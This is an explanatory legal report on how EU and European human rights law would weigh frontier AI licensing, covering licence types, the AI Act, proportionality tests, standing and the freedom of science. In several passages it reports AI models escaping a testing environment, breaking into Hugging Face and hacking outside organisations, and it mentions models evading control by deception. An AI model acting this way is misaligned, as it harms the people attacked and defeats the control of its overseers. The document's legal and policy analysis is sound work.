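# Which fundamental rights would frontier AI licensing restrict in Europe, and how much would they weigh?

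## What would an AI licence demand, and how do European courts test a restriction of rights?

Under frontier AI licensing, developers of the most capable AI models need official permission before they train a model, before they release it, or both. The European Union has no such licence. If the EU or a member state introduced one, it would restrict what people and companies may do, including some freedoms that are fundamental rights. Two documents protect these rights. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (the Charter) binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the EU's highest court, interprets it. The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) binds 46 states, including every EU member, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies it.

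Neither court has ruled on an AI licence, so any account of how they would rule is an inference from the two texts and from judgments about other restrictions.

### Where the idea of a licence comes from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early and fairly careful statement of the idea. The white paper, by two dozen authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, concerns foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model so capable that it could pose a severe risk to public safety. Its examples are models that mount unprecedented cyberattacks, produce highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, evade human control by deception, or let a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon. The definition includes models that have not yet been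 shown to be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues thought in 2023 that the models then in use did not yet have such abilities, and they wanted rules that would apply before anyone knew whether the next model did.

They gave three reasons for singling these models out. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Once a model is in wide use, its developer can't reliably prevent misuse. And models spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards. For each of these reasons, a penalty after the event may come too late, which is the basic argument for requiring permission first. Still, the white paper proposes licences cautiously, as one way to enforce safety standards alongside a supervisory authority with power to punish violations. It suggests licensing the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI. The group worried about both overregulating and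 moving too slowly.

*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the suggestion into a procedure, modelled mainly on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types. A developer planning a training run above a large computation threshold first applies for a training authorisation. The application covers the model's details, a timetable, a forecast of how the model's abilities will grow, and proof that agreed safety and security measures are in place. During training, which is monitored, the regulator lists the requirements the model must meet before release, and the developer designs an experiment for each one. After training, the experiments are run and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating the conditions of legal deployment and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

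In this report, a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. This follows *Certified Safe*, whose definition of "frontier AI" also does not mention danger. A state would have to show in court that a model is dangerous, so the definition should not assume it.

### Five measures

A state can intervene at different points in a model's life, and the choice of point largely determines whose rights it restricts.

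| Measure | Who must ask | For what | What a refusal or ban stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training licence | A developer planning a training run above a stated size | Permission to start the run | The model's coming into existence |
| Release licence | A developer with a finished model | Permission to offer it to customers or the public | Sale and public access; the developer keeps the model |
| Open-weights ban | Nobody, since no permission is available | Nothing | Publication of the model's numerical parameters (its weights), with which anyone could run it; access through the developer's own servers stays legal |
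| Publication licence | A researcher or company whose results the authorities judge dangerous | Permission to publish them | The paper, method or code reaching other people |
| Capability limit | Nobody, for as long as the limit lasts | Nothing | Training or release of any model beyond a stated ability or size; a pause is the temporary form |

A release licence would still let a developer use an unlicensed model inside the company, which *Certified Safe* gives as an example of how developers might evade an approval scheme. Internal use can be dangerous, as when OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A release licence alone might do nothing about such an event, whereas a training licence could set security conditions for the training run and the tests that follow it.

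The reason for the open-weights ban is that nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it. The ban is narrower than a release licence in that the developer may still sell access, but harsher in that no safety test will lift it. A capability limit is harsh in the same way, because a developer with excellent evidence that its model is safe has no regulator to submit that evidence to. A publication licence is somewhat different from the rest, because it concerns what researchers may tell one another and need not involve a model.

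### The law in force

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in phases. All providers of general-purpose AI models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, although Article 53 exempts providers of some open-source models from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties.

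Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs in this upper layer if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Running together, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about twelve days. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of a model in this layer must test it, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against theft. The systemic risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

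The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then request under Article 93 that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and notes that the rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

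On 11 September 2026, asked about the OpenAI incident, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that a recall is the strongest tool in the Act and that the Commission had not previously raised it publicly in connection with actual incidents.

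None of this amounts to a licence, because a provider needs no approval before release. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it may finish training and release the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission has to find a reason to intervene. Under a licence, the model stays off the market until the authority answers, unless the law treats silence after a deadline as consent. The developer must also prove its case before release. Under the Act, the heaviest duties depend largely on what providers declare about themselves, as a group of civil society organisations complained in an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

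The Act is also weakest before a model's release, where a training licence would be strongest, because it generally exempts testing at that stage. This exemption, which comes up again under the freedom of science, left it unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the Hugging Face break-in, according to New York Times reporting cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its test environment. The other large EU law in this area, the Digital Services Act, does not regulate how companies build or train models, though the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under it.

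A withdrawal order under Article 93 would still affect the company much as a refused release licence would. If a European court ever has to weigh a developer's rights against the danger of its model, the case may well arise from such an order, long before any licence exists.

### The debate in 2026

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen devoted part of her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026 to the risks of advanced AI. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, found her language unusually stark. She spoke of hacking on a scale nobody had expected and of agents escaping their environments. She said the heads of leading AI companies were telling her "it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning models that improve themselves. She also said Europe should "pace the frontier".

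She announced a meeting with the main labs. The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) quotes her plan to ask them "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", which means the companies would do the pacing themselves. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a list of initiatives published with the speech, adds work with like-minded partners on evaluating models, verification and early warning, but does not include a licence.

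One critic, Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines" and a plan for a system that nobody could show to be under human control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing the rhetoric of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, copied almost wholesale. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, thought it ironic that the Commission praised guardrails after working with the industry to loosen its digital rules. Even Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own party, said that enforcement of the AI Act fell short of what he wanted.

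No public proposal for an EU licence seems to have followed by early December 2026. In late September the New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to tighten regulation at all, given the possible cost if other countries did not do the same. Since then the Commission has worked on an international agreement, which it hopes will be easier to reach after President Trump's losses in the US midterm elections, and has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. The open letter, whose signatories include members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called for enforcement of the existing law, escalating as far as fines and removal from the market. It also asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computation and test results. A licensing authority would need that capacity, but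 the letter, as Uuk summarises it, did not ask for a licence. In *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, Pliauškaitė's review of November's developments for an association of privacy professionals, the headline initiatives were on digital fairness and quantum technology.

Courts judge the specific text of a law, and no such text exists yet for an AI licence. But the tests they would apply are well settled.

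### The Charter's test

A court first asks whether the state has interfered with a right, meaning that it has restricted conduct or property the right protects. If it has, the state must justify the interference under Article 52(1) of the Charter, which applies to nearly all the rights at issue here. The justification has four parts.

**A basis in law.** The restriction must be "provided for by law". People must be able to find the rule and foresee, to a reasonable degree, how it will apply to them. The rule must also set limits on the authorities' powers. An official's decision to block a model on a hunch would fail this test, even if the hunch were right.

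**Respect for the essence.** Every right has a core, or essence, that no aim can justify taking away. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice considered a directive that made telecoms companies store data about practically everyone's calls and messages. It held that the directive did not affect the essence of privacy, because the companies did not keep the content, but struck it down as disproportionate. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications did violate the essence. Findings that a law violates the essence of a right are rare. Legal scholars disagree about whether the essence is a fixed core or just a name for restrictions so severe that no balancing could justify them.

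The measure must have a **legitimate aim**. It must genuinely serve an objective of general interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights of others. States seldom lose on this point.

Courts decide most cases on **proportionality**, which they test in three steps. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it contributes to the aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that no other measure would serve the aim equally well while restricting the right less. Finally, the court balances the burden on the right against the gain for the aim. A measure can pass the first two steps and still fail the third, because even the only effective measure may burden the right too heavily for what it achieves.

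Judges review some restrictions much more strictly than others. Where a law involves complicated political, economic or scientific choices, the Court of Justice usually gives the legislature broad discretion and intervenes only if the measure is "manifestly inappropriate". In *Fedesa* (1990), it applied this test and upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals, even though the science was in dispute. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, it reviewed the law strictly because the interference was serious and privacy was at stake. Judges could therefore review the same licence leniently when a company complains about its business and much more strictly when somebody complains about speech or privacy.

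### The Convention's test, and how the two fit together

When a state restricts privacy, expression or some other rights, the Strasbourg court asks whether the restriction is "prescribed by law", whether it pursues one of the aims that the Convention lists for that right, and whether it is "necessary in a democratic society".

The European Convention on Human Rights requires a legal basis for a restriction, much as the Charter does, and its list of permitted aims is closed. For expression, the aims in Article 10(2) include national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of health, all of which could cover a dangerous AI model. They do not include the promotion of domestic industry, so a government would find its licence much harder to defend if it had revealed in parliament that the real purpose was to hold back American competitors.

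The classic judgment on necessity is *Handyside* (1976), about a British ban on a book for schoolchildren. The judges explained that "necessary" is weaker than "indispensable" but stronger than "useful" or "desirable". The state must show a pressing social need, give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the restriction proportionate to its aim. Under this test, judges do not separately check whether a restriction leaves the essence of a right intact, though one that empties a right is unlikely to be proportionate.

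The Strasbourg court leaves states some discretion, called the margin of appreciation. The margin is wider where European countries disagree about a question or where national authorities are better placed to judge it, and narrower where the restriction affects political speech or an intimate part of private life. The court also considers how a restriction was adopted. In *Animal Defenders International* (2013), it upheld a British ban on political advertising on television by nine votes to eight, and the majority gave considerable weight to how thoroughly Parliament had examined the question. Thorough, documented scrutiny by the legislature could therefore help an AI licence survive a challenge.

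The Convention sets a looser test for restrictions on property. Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 lets states control the use of property in the general interest, and the court asks whether they have struck a fair balance between that interest and the owner's.

Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, a right that corresponds to a Convention right has the same meaning and scope, and EU law may protect it more but not less. According to the official explanations to the Charter, private life, expression and property all have counterparts in the Convention, but the freedom to conduct a business does not. The freedom of science has no separate counterpart either, although the explanations refer to the Convention's limits on expression when discussing it. If an EU licence restricted expression, the Luxembourg judges could not give a developer less protection than the Strasbourg court would. For a complaint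 that the licence restricted business, they would have only the Charter and their own case law to apply.

### A release licence, step by step

A hypothetical EU regulation requires a licence to offer a general-purpose model in the EU if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the AI Act, issues the licences. The applicant submits test results on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Office must answer within 90 days, can attach conditions to a licence and must give reasons for a refusal. In this example, a developer is refused a licence and challenges the refusal in court.

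Refusing a licence clearly interferes with the freedom to conduct a business, because the company may not sell what it has made. It is harder to tell whether the refusal also restricts the freedom of science or expression.

On the basis in law, the 10^26 threshold is clear, and a developer knows before training starts whether it will cross it. The standard for passing is less clear. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation, and *Certified Safe* lists the difficulty of drafting specific and complete requirements among the main obstacles to any approval scheme. The developer would argue that "acceptable risk" means whatever the Office decides in each case. The Commission would answer that laws on hazardous technology often state a general standard and leave the details to technical rules, and that nobody could write a permanent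 list of requirements for a technology that changes every few months.

The Commission's case that licensing respects the essence of the developer's rights seems strong at first, because the company may still train models, study them, write about them and sell smaller ones. The developer's best reply would be evidence that the Office had never granted a licence, which would make the procedure a ban in practice.

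The aim would probably cause little dispute, as public security and the protection of life are objectives that both courts recognise.

A measure can be suitable without solving the whole problem, but the Commission would have to show that the licence makes some real contribution and that its gaps do not make the scheme incoherent. The licence does not address internal use or a model that escapes during testing. It also relies on computation, which is a crude measure of danger because better data and algorithms can produce a very capable model below the threshold.

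On necessity, the developer's best argument is that the AI Act already lets the Commission evaluate a model, demand changes and order a recall, so it does not also need a veto in advance. The Commission would reply that a recall comes after the damage, and cannot retrieve weights that someone has stolen or published in the meantime. The developer might then ask why the Office refused outright, since a refusal is harder to defend if a licence with conditions would have dealt with the risk. Anderljung and colleagues described a range of outcomes between free release and no release, and thought that deployment with appropriate safeguards would often be the right one.

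The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting cited in Uuk. A staff that small can hardly monitor every model already on the market, which favours a system where developers must submit proof. But the same 40 people would have to read the applications, and a backlog would burden rights in a way the legislature never voted for.

The remaining step is balancing. On the developer's side are the length of the delay, the lost sales, and the loss to researchers and users who wanted the model. These depend heavily on the regulator's deadline. *Certified Safe* reports that the US drug law of 1938 gave the regulator 60 days to refuse a new medicine, and that Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide. An AI model can lose its lead within a season, so a delay of three or six months is long. On the Commission's side is the harm that the refusal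 makes less likely, roughly weighted by how likely it was. How a court would weigh that harm depends on what evidence it accepts about a disaster that has not happened, and on how much of the judgement it leaves to the legislature.

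## Who can invoke these rights against an AI licence?

Most of the companies that would need a frontier AI licence are American or Chinese, but the Charter and the Convention reserve very few rights for Europeans. The Charter gives freedom of expression and the right to property to "everyone". Its articles on scientific research and the freedom to conduct a business do not specify who holds these rights. Article 15(2) grants the freedom to work and provide services in any member state to "every citizen of the Union", so the drafters limited a right by nationality when they meant to. The Convention obliges each state to secure its rights to "everyone within their jurisdiction".

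### Companies, and foreign companies in particular

A company can hold some fundamental rights but not others. It cannot claim the right to life, and in *Schecke* (2010) the Court of Justice held that a legal person can claim protection of its personal data only where its name identifies a human being. A company can, however, invoke the economic rights. The Convention's property clause expressly covers "every natural or legal person", and in *Autronic* (1990) the Strasbourg court held that freedom of expression also protects companies, even when their motive is commercial. Autronic, a Swiss electronics firm, wanted to show Soviet television, received by satellite dish, at a trade fair, and the Swiss authorities refused permission.

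The EU courts have dealt most directly with whether foreign companies have fundamental rights in disputes over sanctions. In July 2010 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, froze the funds of several Iranian firms that it linked to Iran's nuclear programme. When Bank Mellat sued, the Council replied that the bank was an arm of the Iranian state and that states, as guarantors of fundamental rights, cannot hold them. European Law Blog's *General Court rulings on Iranian Banks threaten to torpedo EU’s foreign policy* (2013) reports that the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, firmly rejected this argument. The court found no rule of EU law that stops even an arm of a non-member state from relying on fundamental rights, and no proof that the bank was one.

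On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) was more cautious. It held that any entity that sues in the EU courts may invoke the rights of the defence, the right to effective judicial protection and the authorities' duty to give reasons. Whether a state entity may also complain of disproportionate treatment is a question for the merits of each case. The Court took this distinction from *Kala Naft* (2013), a case about the purchasing arm of Iran's national oil company.

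The reservation concerns only state entities, so it is irrelevant to a privately owned American laboratory. It could matter to a Chinese developer under state control, because most cases are decided on proportionality. The best argument against such a developer comes from the Council in *Bank Mellat*, which argued that Article 34 of the Convention bars governmental organisations from suing in Strasbourg, so they should not be able to rely on the Charter either. The developer's best counterargument is *Rosneft* (2017), in which the Court of Justice examined a Russian state-controlled oil company's complaints about business and property and rejected them on their substance. An EU court would therefore probably hear a state-controlled laboratory's complaint in full.

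A company that can invoke these rights may still lose, however. Turmo (2013), in *The ECJ further clarifies the standard of proof required for restrictive measures*, reports that Kala Naft lost because its trade in equipment for the oil and gas industry sufficiently linked it to the nuclear programme. The Court of Justice also held, contrary to the lower court, that a risk of wrongdoing can justify sanctions. Refusal of an AI licence would also be based on risk. Bank Mellat won, largely because the Council gave vague reasons and disclosed some of its material too late. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, reasons must be "individual, specific and concrete". In a companion case that Turmo describes, the Council lost after withholding its evidence against the company Fulmen on security grounds without offering even a summary.

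An AI regulator that relied on secret intelligence about a model's usefulness for weapons would face the same problem. But the Council had to prove its accusations against the banks, whereas a licensing law would put the burden of proof on the developer, so the regulator might need only to explain why the developer's evidence was inadequate.

### Selling in Europe and training abroad

A release licence would presumably cover foreign companies that sell in the EU, as the AI Act does. If the AI Office refused a Californian company a licence, the company would lose access to European customers through a decision by an EU institution, and the Charter binds EU institutions whoever their decisions affect.

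A company that trains its model in Texas and offers nothing in Europe has nothing to challenge if EU law places no obligations on it, because there is no interference with its rights. It would have grounds for a complaint if it rented a data centre in Finland for the training run, because a training licence would then apply to its activity inside the EU.

The EU might well prefer a rule between these cases, which would let a developer train anywhere but sell in Europe only if the training met EU safety conditions. The Court of Justice accepted something similar in *European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients* (2016). EU law bans the sale of cosmetics whose safety the maker has proved by new animal tests, and the Court held that the ban can cover tests carried out abroad to satisfy rules elsewhere, if the maker uses the results to get the product onto the EU market. A developer could answer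 that the AI rule reaches much further, because one training run serves the whole world and Europe would in effect be regulating training for every market. The Commission would say that the developer remains free to stay out of the EU market. The precedent favours the Commission, but it settles only whether the EU may regulate, so the developer could still argue that the condition is disproportionate.

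### Universities, researchers, start-ups and users

A licence also affects people who will never apply for one. Their rights differ from the developer's, and in some cases may be harder to override.

A university can claim the freedom of science in its own name, because the Court of Justice held in *Commission v Hungary* (2020) that academic freedom protects institutions as well as individual scholars. That case concerned a law that drove the Central European University out of Budapest. A public university may have trouble bringing a claim in Strasbourg because of Article 34, which the Council cited against Bank Mellat. The judges there look at a body's independence from government more than at who owns it, so in 2007 they let Iran's state-owned shipping line sue Turkey. Individual researchers face no such obstacle, and can plead the freedom of science under the Charter and freedom of expression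 under both the Charter and the Convention.

Start-ups seldom train models large enough to need a licence. A refusal hurts them mostly as customers who had planned to build a product on another developer's model. They can invoke their freedom to conduct a business, but the refusal affects them less directly than it affects the developer. Ordinary users, whose interests lie mainly in expression and privacy, are affected even less directly.

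### Three ways into court

Article 263(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets a person or company challenge an EU act directly in Luxembourg. The case starts in the General Court, normally within two months plus ten days. The claimant must fit one of three descriptions:

- The act is addressed to the claimant, as a licence refusal is addressed to the applicant.
- The act is of "direct and individual concern" to the claimant.
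- The act is a "regulatory act" that concerns the claimant directly and needs no implementing measures.

Individual concern is hard to show. Under *Plaumann* (1963), the act must affect claimants because of attributes or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else, much as if it had named them. Clementine importers failed this test because anybody could take up importing clementines, just as anybody can take up studying or using AI models.

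The route for regulatory acts is easier, but the Court of Justice held in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013) that it excludes legislation. It would therefore exclude a licensing regulation passed by Parliament and Council, but might cover technical rules that the Commission adopted under that regulation, for example to lower the computation threshold. Standing under this route can still be disputed. In a later sanctions case, the General Court (2016) had to examine whether a measure needed implementing and whether it concerned Bank Mellat directly.

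Despite these rules, a developer that challenges the refusal of its own licence can argue in the same case, under Article 277, that the regulation behind the refusal is invalid. Delay is the greater problem, because a judgment usually takes over a year. The court can suspend a decision in the meantime, but it requires serious and irreparable harm, and financial loss rarely qualifies. Suspending a refusal also would not in itself grant a licence.

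Those who cannot sue directly may reach the Court of Justice through a national court. Under Article 267, a national judge who doubts whether an EU act is valid refers the question to the Court of Justice, which alone can strike the act down. The case must involve a genuine national dispute, such as an appeal against a fine. Under *TWD* (1994), a developer that clearly could have sued directly but missed the deadline cannot raise the same point later in a national court.

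The remaining route is an application against a state to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The applicant must be personally affected, must have tried the available national remedies, and must apply within four months of the final national decision.

### Why it matters who issues the licence

The EU has not joined the Convention, so the European Court of Human Rights rejects applications against it, as the court's *European Union law in the Court's case-law* (2025) explains. Applications against the member states also fail if those states took no part in the dispute. In *Connolly* (2008), a dismissed Commission official brought a case against 15 member states and failed because only EU bodies had dealt with the dispute. If the AI Office alone refuses a licence, the developer most likely has no case in Strasbourg.

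If a member state enforces the refusal, for example by ordering a cloud company to take the model offline, that state can be sued, but it benefits from the Bosphorus presumption. In 2005 the Strasbourg court held that a state which does no more than carry out its EU obligations is presumed to respect the Convention, because the EU protects fundamental rights to a comparable standard. In that case, Ireland had impounded an aircraft leased by a Turkish airline in 1993, as an EU regulation on sanctions against Yugoslavia required. To rebut the presumption, the applicant has to show that the protection in its case was "manifestly deficient".

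That test is hard to meet. The applicant in *Avotiņš v. Latvia* (2016), which concerned the enforcement of a Cypriot judgment, failed, as Conflict of Laws' *Avotins v Latvia presumption of equivalent protection not rebutted* reports. An applicant succeeded in *Bivolaru and Moldovan v. France* (2021), but that complaint concerned inhuman prison conditions after a surrender to Romania, and the judges are unlikely to treat a lost product launch as seriously.

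The presumption has two conditions. EU law must have left the national authority no discretion, and the EU's own system of judicial review must have been fully used. In *Michaud* (2012), about French lawyers' duty to report suspected money laundering, the court did not apply the presumption, partly because the French judges had declined to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. Whether an AI licensing law met the first condition would depend on its drafting. In *Recalibrating the ‘Strict Obligations’ Requirement of the Bosphorus Doctrine of Equivalent Protection*, Pergantis (2024) finds that the case law ranges from strict obligations through "qualified discretion" to full discretion. A regulation that required national authorities to block every unlicensed model would fall at the strict end. If it instead let them decide whether a model's risk was acceptable, their decisions would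 probably be subject to ordinary review.

A licence that a member state created on its own would get no presumption, and the Strasbourg court would apply its usual tests in full. The Charter might apply as well. In *Pfleger* (2014), about Austrian licences for gambling machines, the Court of Justice held that a national rule which restricts trade between member states must also respect the Charter. Free movement of services belongs to EU companies, but an American laboratory could rely on it through an Irish subsidiary. The laboratory would also argue that the AI Act leaves no room for a national licence, and might win on that ground without any court considering fundamental rights.

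### Will the EU join the Convention?

Since 2009 the EU treaties have required the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2014 the Court of Justice rejected a draft accession agreement. *EU accession to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, counts 11 objections in that ruling. Negotiators provisionally agreed on a revised text in March 2023. *Between lights and shadows*, an analysis of the revised text, reports that the Commission asked the Court of Justice for an opinion on it on 21 November 2025, and that one problem was still open. The treaties keep most foreign-policy acts outside the Court of Justice's jurisdiction, and the revised text does not settle whether the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg may review them.

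The Court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession* (Butler, 2026) argues that the Court should reject the accession agreement again, because in 2014 it would not let the Strasbourg court review foreign-policy acts that EU judges could not review, and the treaties have not changed since. An AI licence would probably rest on the EU's internal market powers, where this problem does not arise, but an objection over foreign policy would still block the whole agreement. Even after a favourable opinion, the agreement would still need to be ratified.

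After the EU joined the European Convention on Human Rights, a developer that lost in the EU courts could take the EU itself to the European Court of Human Rights. If the case was against a member state for enforcing an EU rule, the EU could join as a co-respondent, and the two would share responsibility for any violation. It is uncertain whether the Bosphorus presumption would survive. Imamović (2024), in *Post-EU Accession to the ECHR*, argues that the European Court of Human Rights should abandon it.

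### An American laboratory and a Dutch research group

Suppose the AI Office refuses a release licence to a US laboratory. A research group at a Dutch university had agreed with the laboratory to study how the model behaves when it believes nobody is monitoring it, and the refusal stops the project.

The laboratory can sue in the General Court because the refusal is addressed to it. The group's complaint is sympathetic, but it would probably lack standing under *Plaumann* because it is one of many groups that might have wanted the model. It could ask to intervene on the laboratory's side, but an intervener can only support a party's case, and the laboratory may prefer to focus on lost revenue. The group would do better to ask the AI Office for permission to use the model for research only. If the law provides for such permission, a refusal would be addressed to the group, or to the university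 if the group has no legal personality.

If the Netherlands had refused the licence under its own law, the Convention would be central from the first hearing. Dutch courts may not test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they must set it aside if it conflicts with a binding treaty right. The group would have to show an interest that does not derive from its agreement with the laboratory, and a fundamental right can provide one.

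| Claimant | The AI Office refuses under EU law | A Dutch authority refuses under Dutch law |
|---|---|---|
| US laboratory | General Court, then an appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Business, property, expression and perhaps science; also the right to be heard and the duty to give reasons. | Dutch courts, then Strasbourg. Property and expression under the Convention; business and science only if the Charter applies. |
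| University | Intervention, or its own action if the Office refuses it research access. Science and expression. | Dutch courts. Expression under the Convention; science if the Charter applies. Strasbourg may reject a public university as a governmental body. |
| Individual researchers | The same routes as the university, with the same rights. | Dutch courts, then Strasbourg. Expression under the Convention; science if the Charter applies. |

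Under the EU licence, the claimant whose complaint is largely commercial has the easiest access to a judge. The researchers may have the more persuasive argument, but a judge might never hear it unless the legislature gives them their own procedure.

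## Is building a frontier model protected scientific research?

The American laboratory and the Dutch research group would both invoke the freedom of science. Article 13 of the Charter protects it without defining research: "The arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint ..."

Judges must take account of the Charter's official Explanations, although these are not law themselves. The Explanations to Article 13, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reproduces in *Article 13*, derive the right mainly from freedom of thought and expression. Researchers must exercise it with regard to human dignity, and the state may limit it for the aims that Article 10 of the Convention lists for expression. Preventing a catastrophe would be a permitted aim for a licence, but saving electricity might not be if the Court of Justice treated the Convention's list as closed for science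 too. However, in its one judgment on academic freedom, the Court applied Article 52(1) of the Charter, which permits a wider range of aims.

### Research, academic freedom and resources

The sentence on research protects an activity, whoever carries it out. Academic freedom belongs to scholars and universities, and also covers activities other than research, such as teaching, criticism and running the institution. Gabriel Toggenburg, who teaches EU law at Graz, points out in Eurac Research's *The 13th of all EU-r rights* that research must be free of constraint, while academic freedom need "(only?)" be respected. This difference in wording seems to matter little, since Article 52(1) allows limits on both.

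Neither sentence entitles a researcher to money, chips or somebody else's model. The Commission took the same approach on 2 December 2026, when it proposed a European Research Area Act to protect scientific freedom (ABC Color, *Bruselas propone blindar la libertad científica y ligar fondos a planes*, 2026). Under the act, researchers could choose their own questions and methods, draw conclusions that the authorities dislike and, subject to lawful agreements with their funders, decide how and when to publish. Maassen and Palmowski (2026), in *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom*, stress that none of this entitles anyone to funding. The act would also stop public authorities from making research questions depend on political or ideological approval. This rule would probably not prevent a safety licence, because that involves a different kind of approval.

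The proposal is still far from adoption. In its *Resolution on the upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act*, the European Parliament asked for a separate law on scientific freedom with its own legal basis, but the Commission put the protection in a broader act.

Freedom to do research is different from a claim to resources, so the Dutch group has no right to the American laboratory's model if the laboratory does not want to share it. But if the laboratory is willing and the state forbids it, the state has taken away access that the researchers had already secured, which looks much more like a constraint on research.

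### The developer's argument

A developer who wanted to bring a training run under Article 13 would need three premises: that research is a methodical search for new knowledge, that large training runs produce such knowledge, and that the article protects corporate and applied research as well as the academic kind. If all three hold, a training licence restricts protected research and the state must justify it. Four examples show where the premises are strong:

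- A university group takes an existing model apart to find out how it represents a false statement. This kind of work, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, is called interpretability.
- A company trains a large model by a new method, to see whether the method works at that size.
- A company trains a larger version of last year's model by the same recipe, in order to sell it.
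- A company's AI agents choose the hypotheses, write the code and launch the training runs, and a few employees check the results.

**Research is a methodical search for new knowledge.** The German Constitutional Court gave a similar definition in 1973, when it described science as any serious and planned attempt to find out the truth. Wyber (2026) reports in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU instrument defines research in its operative provisions, although copyright and data protection law both rely on the idea. The Commission has proposed a definition for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It would cover work that adds to scientific knowledge or applies existing knowledge in new ways, provided the work aims to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing and follows ethical standards.

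The university study passes all of these tests. So does the experimental run, if the company planned it to answer a question. The larger version of last year's model is doubtful, because it is meant to be a product. The definitions describe an activity and do not specify whether a human must perform each step, so using agents does not rule out research, just as a chemist who lets a robot mix the samples is still doing chemistry.

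**Large training runs produce new knowledge.** The developer can support this claim with an argument made by advocates of licensing. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier models regulated partly because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. If nobody can tell what a model will be able to do until it is trained, then training it is an experiment, even when the method is old. A government would find it awkward to argue both that the outcome is too unpredictable to allow without a licence and that the run is routine manufacturing. The developer could add that some questions, such as whether an ability appears at a certain size, can't be answered by training a smaller model.

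The government can reasonably reply that surprise alone does not make an activity research. An engineer who builds an unusually long bridge will learn something from it, but the work is still construction. Under the OECD's manual for counting research spending, work qualifies as research only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and recorded so that others can use or reproduce the result. The company's experimental run can meet these criteria, even if the "others" are only colleagues in the same firm. The scale-up for sale meets them in part at best, unless the company also designed comparisons into the run.

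Making the object of study can be part of the research. Chemists have to synthesise a compound before they can test it, and few people would say that the research starts after the synthesis. A government might also argue that training a model isn't research because all the knowledge comes from studying the finished model, but that argument would exclude the chemists' synthesis too.

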